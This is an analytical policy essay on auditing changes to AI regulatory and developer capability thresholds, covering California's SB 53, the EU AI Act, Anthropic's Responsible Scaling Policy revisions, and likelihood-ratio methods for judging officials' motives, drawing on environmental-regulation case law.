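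A formula can also keep producing numbers after they stop being useful. Erben and colleagues worry that developers might reuse old base models and add new abilities through further training that takes little compute. Total compute would then barely rise, and no compute threshold, fixed or relative, would identify the dangerous models. They also note that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A sensible regulator would want to depart from the formula in either case, so Erben and colleagues would allow emergency changes.

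The formula reduces the work of auditing only if the exception to it is narrow. If officials may depart from the formula only after publishing evidence of a specific new danger or a failure of the measure, outsiders can concentrate on those few decisions. Under an exception for whenever circumstances require it, every change needs the same audit as before.

### Advice that the decision-maker can reject

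Scheduled advice leaves the decision with politicians but lets outsiders compare that decision with the advice. California's Department of Technology must start giving such advice on SB 53's definitions by January 2027. The standard for this advice, given in the state's list of required reports under California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, is that the definitions should accurately reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. Under SB 53, the department should also aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

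Competitiveness is not part of that standard. The legislature can still consider it, and can ignore the department's advice without saying why. Suppose the department recommends keeping the threshold at 10^26 and the legislature raises it to 10^27 a few months later on safety grounds. An auditor would want to know what safety evidence the legislators had that the department lacked. But the department is part of the state's executive branch, so a governor with strong views on the threshold might influence the advice before anyone outside saw it.

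Earlier drafts of SB 53 had a stronger mechanism. They would have let the state's attorney general change the definitions by regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced this power with the yearly report to address opponents' concerns. The analysis lists several other concessions made for the same purpose, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

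Official documents rarely give the political reason for a threshold, but this one does. It does not name the opponents, and legislators may also have thought $500 million was a better threshold on its merits. The other concession affects every future audit, because an attorney general who changed the definitions would have had to follow the state's rulemaking procedure and defend the result in court, while the legislature does not have to give reasons.

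The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise on whether particular models pose systemic risk. The panel can also formally alert the European Commission to a model, which the Commission can then designate as posing systemic risk. But the Act does not require the Commission to consult the panel before changing the compute threshold, or to explain why if it disagrees with the panel. The Commission only has to consult experts chosen by the member states, two of which have asked for a higher threshold.

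US air pollution law goes further by requiring the EPA to explain any proposed limit that differs in an important way from its scientific advisers' recommendation. In 2008 the agency set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion, although its advisers had unanimously recommended between 60 and 70. It argued that the evidence of harm at lower levels was too uncertain. A federal appeals court accepted that explanation in 2013, partly because the advisers had not made clear how much of their recommendation was based on science and how much on a view about how cautious the policy should be.

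The duty forced the agency to identify the point of disagreement, though it did not produce the limit the scientists wanted. A similar duty on the Commission would be most useful if the scientific panel separated its findings about models from its opinion on where the threshold should be.

### Reasons for developers' own thresholds

AI developers also set thresholds for themselves. A company might decide to add stronger safeguards once a model can give an amateur serious help with making a biological weapon. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which contain these capability thresholds. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

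The law does not specify how detailed the justification must be, and it does not require any agency to review each one. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules offer weak protection against pretext, because a company that loosened a threshold to save money could publish a sound technical argument that contains no false statements.

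Outsiders may also lack the information to test the argument. Under California's SB 53, the public cannot obtain the risk summaries that large developers send the state through a records request. Outside scrutiny then depends largely on employees, whom the law protects if they report certain dangers or violations.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to record how and why they changed their safety framework every time they update it, even for small changes. They must give an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to deal with systemic risk.

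In California the public sees the justification but no official has to study it, while in the EU officials receive everything and the public may see little. The EU's approach allows a better audit if the AI Office has time to compare each explanation with the company's test results, but it may not have the time with so few people to evaluate models.

### Anthropic's policy change

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good example of what an auditor can learn from published reasons. The policy, adopted in 2023, linked thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they would require. Anthropic called it a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, and many people took that as a promise to pause if necessary. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a very different version.

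| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If adequate safeguards are not ready | Implied that the company would pause | Promises a delay only in some cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Protecting models from theft by the most capable states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for automating AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that could compress two years of AI progress into one |
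| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | In force | Still in force |

Anthropic was open about the role of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

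Anthropic disclosed the competitive reason for the change, so it is not a simple pretext. But the company's safety argument and its commercial interest both favour staying at the frontier. A company would drop an unconditional promise to pause if it sincerely believed the world was safer with it in the lead, or if it mainly wanted to protect its sales, so the published reasons cannot show which motive was behind the change.

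Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is some evidence of sincerity, because a delay would cost money even then. It is not strong evidence, because Anthropic itself judges whether it has such a lead and may never find that it does. Its conduct on regulation is another test. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company that sees a collective action problem should push hard for stronger rules. They think Anthropic has done less of this than its own reasoning calls for.

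The timing of the change also matters. Under the old policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic would have had to publish a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported in its public log of changes that its latest model had not crossed this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The company removed the threshold two weeks later.

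A company would have acted at about that time whether it wanted to avoid an approaching obligation or had sincerely found the threshold too vague to apply. Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for more capable future models, and it published one on 10 February, so the change saved it less work than it would appear from the dates.

Williams and Freund fear that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies more likely to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. The new version introduced regular reports on overall risk and a public list of safety goals, but Anthropic still largely sets the goals and grades itself. Some critics said they had lost trust in its commitments. The old policy contained a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones, but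 Williams and Freund say it failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding.

Even so, they became more favourable, because they preferred an honest account of the constraints to a promise the company would not keep. They also describe a problem with the old policy that applies to any strict rule fixed in advance. Crossing a threshold could have forced a costly pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. When the organisation that stands to lose from a rule also does the measuring, an incentive to loosen the threshold can become an incentive to skew the measurements.

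Anthropic gave no reasons for some of the changes. Williams and Freund point out, for example, that the new policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. They guess that Anthropic may no longer think these risks likely to cause a catastrophe. Readers would have noticed such omissions more easily in a marked-up comparison with the old text. The company's log includes one for each of the next three versions, but not for this one.

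SB 53 was already in force by then, but its duty to publish a justification may not have applied. Anthropic says it meets the law's requirements through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. An auditor has to track changes to both documents, because a company could weaken its voluntary policy without changing the one it wrote for the regulator.

Anthropic has since changed the research threshold twice more. In April 2026 it explained that the threshold referred to a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a whole, not in the productivity of researchers. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without AI tools but stayed constant with them, the tools would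 have doubled the pace, but the threshold would not be crossed.

The company said it made this change because it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that. This reason is specific enough for people to dispute, and to hold the company to if progress does speed up. In May, the company said only that revising its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons would "better track the threat model of concern". Nobody could tell from this whether the threshold had gone up or down.

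## Combining the evidence, and what no audit of motives can show

Auditors who have examined the technical data, the files and the lobbying records usually have conflicting evidence. They can combine it using likelihood ratios, which measure how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. The auditor starts with the odds that seemed fair before the search and multiplies them by the ratio for each piece of evidence. The arithmetic is easy, but the numbers are matters of judgement, and some questions about motive can't be answered however good the evidence gets.

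### An invented case in numbers

In a hypothetical case, a ministry raises its compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and explains that models in that range have proved safe. An auditor asks whether cost drove the change or the ministry would have raised the threshold anyway. The auditor starts by treating these explanations as equally likely (odds of 1 to 1).

The auditor finds a leaked note in which a senior official discusses exempting one firm, and an independent expert report that had already recommended the same change. The auditor also learns that the ministry skipped its usual public consultation, then estimates how probable each of these three findings would be under each explanation.

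| Evidence | Probability if cost drove the change | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Odds that cost drove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| Leaked note about one firm | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 for | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| Independent expert report | 20% | 60% | 3 to 1 against | 4 to 3 (57%) |
| Skipped consultation | 45% | 30% | 1.5 to 1 for | 2 to 1 (67%) |

Only the ratio between the two percentages in a row affects the result, so the note would count just as much if the figures were 4% and 1%. The expert report counts against the cost explanation because independent experts mostly recommend a change when the technical case is good, and a ministry with a good technical case is more likely to have acted for that reason alone. The report doesn't refute the cost explanation, since a ministry that wanted to help developers would also have welcomed it.

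Multiplying works only if each ratio is estimated in light of the evidence already counted. Suppose the leaked note told staff to skip the consultation. Anyone who had read the note would then expect no consultation under either explanation, so the missing consultation has a ratio of 1, and the final odds are 4 to 3, or 57%. Press coverage makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. If three newspapers report the same note and the auditor counts it three times, a ratio of 4 turns into 64.

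The 67% is the probability that cost was an actual motive. It does not mean that cost made up two-thirds of the reason, or that the safety explanation was probably a pretext, because the ministry may have needed the reassuring tests as well.

### Why two fair observers can disagree

Observers can disagree before they look at any evidence. Someone who has watched this ministry favour companies for years might put the odds that cost drove the change at 3 to 1, while someone who knows it as a careful regulator might put them at 1 to 4. If both accept the ratios in the table, which together double the odds, they finish at 6 to 1 (86%) and 1 to 2 (33%), and still disagree about whether cost was the likely motive.

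Governments have changed too few AI thresholds for past cases to settle the starting odds. An auditor could borrow a base rate from older fields such as air pollution, but would then have to argue about whether those fields are similar enough.

The ratios leave as much room for disagreement. Two observers who both start at even odds might read the same file like this:

| Evidence | Trusting observer | Suspicious observer |
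|---|---|---|
| Leaked note | 2 to 1 for: officials often discuss which firms a rule affects | 8 to 1 for: officials rarely discuss exempting just one |
| Expert report | 5 to 1 against: the experts were free to disagree | 1.5 to 1 against: the ministry picked the experts |
| Skipped consultation | No weight: the ministry often skips it | 2 to 1 for: the ministry almost never skips it |
| Probability that cost drove the change | 29% | 91% |

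Neither observer has made an arithmetic mistake. Writing the numbers down helps them see what to find out next, and some of that is on record, such as how often the ministry skips consultations and who appointed the experts. If the suspicious observer learned that a university had appointed the experts, and accepted 5 to 1 against, the 91% would fall to 76%.

An auditor who publishes a single figure hides all this. It is better to publish the range that reasonable inputs produce. Here that range is 29% to 91%, so the evidence has not settled the question.

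### Many votes and no single mind

The calculation assumes that there is a motive to find, which is fair for a minister but may not be for a parliament. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle put the objection in the title of a 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, notes that schools of legal thought with little else in common agree that a complex body with many members has no subjective intention on the kind of hard question that reaches a court.

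Shepsle drew on voting theory, which shows that a majority's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a parliament consists of three equal groups choosing among three options.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants stable rules for companies | Keep 10^25 | Raise to 10^26 | Raise to 10^26 with stricter duties |
| Wants relief for smaller firms | Raise to 10^26 | Raise to 10^26 with stricter duties | Keep 10^25 |
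| Wants tight control of the largest models | Raise to 10^26 with stricter duties | Keep 10^25 | Raise to 10^26 |

Two of the three groups prefer keeping the threshold to simply raising it, two prefer simply raising it to raising it with stricter duties, and two prefer raising it with stricter duties to keeping it. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. The order of the votes therefore decides the outcome, and there is no single option that this parliament as a whole wanted.

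Some narrower questions do have answers. If 60 of 100 members vote for a higher threshold, 30 because of safety tests and 30 because a company has threatened to leave, the measure needed both groups to pass. Both reasons were actual motives for the decision, although each member had only one. An auditor can also investigate why the person who set the order of the votes chose that order.

The book *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* dismisses the general objection as "cheap intent skepticism". It argues that groups do act and make decisions, and that a reader can work out what a decision meant from its legislative context without imagining a collective mind. That is a good answer for someone interpreting a statute, but it helps an auditor less, because two factions can agree completely on what a threshold means and still have voted for it for different reasons.

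Whether a body can have a purpose may depend more on how it is organised than on how many members it has. A company can have one because its members hand decisions to managers who act for the whole. The European Commission, with its commissioners and departments, is more like a company than a legislature is. An auditor can reasonably ask why the Commission proposed a delegated act, but for Parliament should ask only which arguments the measure needed to get through.

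### Sincere mistakes about one's own reasons

Even a single official who wants to be truthful may give the wrong reason. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They said they had chosen on quality, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons often give whatever cause seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

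A technology minister who raised a threshold to keep a company in the country might, by the time of the announcement, honestly remember the scientists' tests as the deciding reason. Questioning the minister under oath would then produce a sincere but false answer. Confessions can also be mistaken, because a former official who says "it was all politics" may be applying a general theory about governments instead of remembering what happened.

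Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. They objected that some of the experiments used unsuitable statistical tests, and a reanalysis of one found that participants had some access to their reasons. They wanted researchers to ask when people can report accurately, rather than whether they ever can. The best-known exchange was between Nisbett and Wilson and the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, who defended reports that people give while doing a task. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, takes this exchange as typical of how polarised the subject had become. In later experiments, people who described their thinking afterwards forgot or invented a good deal of it, which supported part of the caution on both sides.

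None of these experiments involved ministers. An official who spends months arguing over a threshold may know the reasons better than a shopper who spends a minute choosing stockings, but also has months to make the explanation sound better. Still, the findings are a reason for an auditor to trust a memo written the week of the decision more than an interview given two years later, even if the person interviewed has nothing to hide.

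### Motives that do not divide into shares

A decision can't always be divided into a part that was about safety and a part that was about cost, though people often want to know how much was each. Suppose an all-knowing observer could say how likely a minister was to raise a threshold in each of four situations.

| | No company threat | Company threat |
|---|---|---|
| No reassuring tests | 5% | 25% |
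| Reassuring tests | 15% | 85% |

The tests and the threat together raise the probability by 80 percentage points. If the observer adds the tests first, they account for 10 points and the threat for the other 70. If the observer adds the threat first, it accounts for 20 points and the tests for the other 60. The tests therefore account for either an eighth or three-quarters of the increase, depending on the order, and nothing about the minister makes one order right. Averaging the two orders gives 35 points for the tests and 45 for the threat, but this is a convention for dividing credit and doesn't show what the minister thought.

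The shares depend on the order in which the two considerations are counted because the considerations reinforce each other. If each added a fixed amount whether or not the other was present, the order would not matter. Regressions like those economists ran on pesticide decisions usually assume something close to this. An auditor who suspects that a safety finding gave officials the confidence to do a favour should stop trying to assign shares and ask only whether each consideration was necessary.

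### The documents that reach an outsider

A leaked note is weaker evidence when someone has searched a thousand files to find it. Suppose each file in a ministry that acted to save money has a 4% chance of containing a damaging sentence. In a ministry that acted for other reasons, the chance is still 1%, because officials everywhere joke, speculate and write carelessly.

| Files searched | Chance of at least one damaging sentence if cost drove the change | Chance if it did not | Likelihood ratio |
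|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 1% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 98% | 63% | 1.6 |

Finding at least one such sentence in 100 files is weak evidence. An auditor could recover much of the lost information by also reporting how many there were, since four damaging sentences would be typical of the first ministry and one would be typical of the second, but leakers rarely give that count.

People also look for hidden motives where they already suspect them. The inspectors who found the 34-ton mercury target investigated because seven senators asked them to. In *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (1995) acknowledged this problem in her own evidence. Her best example of officials disguising a policy choice came from what seemed to be the best-documented standard of its kind, and she thought equally vivid cases might be missing only because few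 people had studied other standards so closely. If journalists investigate every loosened threshold and no tightened one, they will find hidden commercial motives only behind loosening. Applying the same search to decisions nobody suspects would show how often damaging sentences turn up anyway.

### Officials learn what reviewers look for

Wagner's article is mainly about how officials adapt, which is a different obstacle. She argued that US agencies exaggerate the part science plays in limits on toxic substances to avoid answering for the policy choices involved. For example, experiments could show how many mice develop tumours after high doses of formaldehyde, but not what low doses do to people, so someone had to choose an assumption. Agencies tended to present such choices as scientific findings.

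According to Wagner, some officials did this without noticing. Others did it knowingly after the science left them with a range of possible numbers, and a few chose the number first and looked for studies afterwards. Her main example of doing it knowingly is the national ozone limit, which the EPA relaxed from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million in 1979. The agency's scientists could not agree on a figure, and the evidence could have justified anything from 0.08 to 0.25. The agency's head, Douglas Costle, settled on what was essentially a compromise after repeated meetings with White House officials who were worried about the economy. He later called the choice "a value judgment". The published explanation devoted 15 pages to scientific justification and four sentences to the economic effects. When industry and environmental groups sued, a federal appeals court accepted that the EPA had weighed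 the studies rationally.

Courts treated a more candid agency worse. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets workplace limits, admitted that nobody could precisely calculate the cancer risk from low levels of benzene. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down its limit and demanded evidence that the risk was significant. Wagner concluded that judges who insist on technical explanations and then decline to examine them closely make the charade "almost obligatory". Critics also discourage candour, since an official who admits to a value judgement invites everyone to propose a different one.

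In the ozone case, the EPA read the Clean Air Act as forbidding any consideration of cost, and Wagner allows that the agency's lawyers may have advised it to publish only scientific reasons. The statute may therefore have done as much as the courts to keep the economic argument from the public. Article 51 of the EU AI Act could have a similar effect.

Wagner's evidence is a set of well-chosen cases, and she called the effect of court review on agencies' behaviour an open question. Although Conrad was a lawyer for the chemical industry's trade association, he found her thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases" in *The Reverse Science Charade* (2003). He added that agencies also do the opposite and exaggerate the limits of science to leave themselves free to choose. An official setting an AI threshold could do either, by claiming that tests prove 10^26 is the right number or that no test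 could ever narrow the choice.

The best evidence that review can improve decisions comes from a paper Wagner herself co-wrote. For *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (2015), Fisher, Pascual and Wagner read all the court rulings on scientific challenges to the EPA's national air quality standards. Over several decades, the agency began to explain how it would weigh studies and handle uncertainty, and judges began to hold it to those methods. Fisher and her co-authors describe the courts as a "necessary irritant". They also call this programme a best case and accept that the EPA might have improved just as quickly without the courts. Pascual worked for the EPA, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

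The temptation may have grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to accept agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Nielson (2026), in *The “Science Charade” After 'Chevron'*, expects some officials to exaggerate scientific findings when they can no longer stretch the law. In his hypothetical example, officials want to restrict a chemical to protect birds, but the law allows this only if the chemical harms public health, so they overstate the danger to people. Nielson argues from incentives rather than a count of cases, and he does not claim that agencies do this all the time. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for less regulation, correctly points out in *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron “Science Charade”* that judges still defer to agencies' technical findings, a rule the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2025.

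Adaptation also affects what officials leave in the files. *A Place for Agency Expertise*, also by Wagner, describes how White House reviewers suggest dozens of changes to some rules, including to their technical explanations, often without leaving any trace. *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* (Wagner, 2025) adds that political officials can control agency scientists' work at every stage and keep their interventions secret by treating them as internal deliberation. They also choose the outside scientists who review that work.

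In the invented case, the leaked note favored a cost motive by 4 to 1 because 40% of cost-driven ministries would leave one, against 10% of the others. If officials with something to hide learn to telephone instead of writing, the 40% might fall to 15%. The ratio would then drop to 1.5 to 1, and the same three pieces of evidence would give a 43% probability of a cost motive instead of 67%. Finding no note is even weaker evidence, since careful officials and honest ones both leave files without one.

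Wagner proposes that judges defer more to agencies that volunteer proof that their scientific work was reliable. This would give officials a reason to keep records instead of avoiding them, although they would still decide what to record.

### Judging the reason and ignoring the motive

Given these difficulties, one could argue that auditors should ignore motives and ask only whether the published reason is good. American lawyers disagree about a legal version of this argument, but auditors don't have to wait for the courts to settle it. In a related argument about statutes, the legal scholar Bell says that legislators' explanations deserve weight because the legislature has given them publicly, whatever its members privately wanted.

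The proposal has advantages. Reasons are public, so anyone can test them, regardless of whether a parliament has a mind or a minister has a good memory. Officials who adapt to this kind of audit by writing better reasons are also doing what the auditor wants.

The 1979 ozone limit is a hard test for auditing reasons. The court reviewed the EPA's reasons, found them rational and missed the value judgement. But a stricter reader could have caught the problem without knowing about Costle's meetings, by asking why the evidence led to 0.12 and not to 0.10, which the agency had proposed months earlier. If the science allowed both, the agency should have told the public how it chose between them. So an auditor of reasons has to insist that officials separate what the evidence shows from what they decided to do about it, as Wagner wanted agencies to do in 1995.

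Judging the reason in that way is enough when the question is whether a threshold is right today. It is also enough when officials will have little discretion later, for instance because a published formula sets the next change.

Motive still matters when the same authority will have to decide again. Suppose new tests in the invented country find that models below the raised threshold are dangerous. An auditor might think the ministry has an 80% chance of restoring the old threshold if cost was not a motive for the first change, but only 20% if it was. With a 67% probability that cost was a motive, the overall chance of restoration is 40%. The careful-regulator observer, who ended at 33%, would put it at 60%. The two may therefore make different plans even if they agree about the quality of the original reason.

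The ministry's response is then also evidence about its motive. If it restores the threshold, the odds that cost drove the first change fall from 2:1 to 1:2. If it refuses, they rise to 8:1. Motive also matters when a ministry cites secret tests, because outsiders cannot judge the reason and have to decide how far to trust the people giving it.

Knowing the motive behind a change is less useful for prediction once the people involved have been replaced. A new minister may not share the old one's wish to please a company, but the company can make the same threat to both. For forecasts more than a few years ahead, knowing who still gains from the threshold, and what they can threaten or offer, is often more useful than knowing the old minister's motive.
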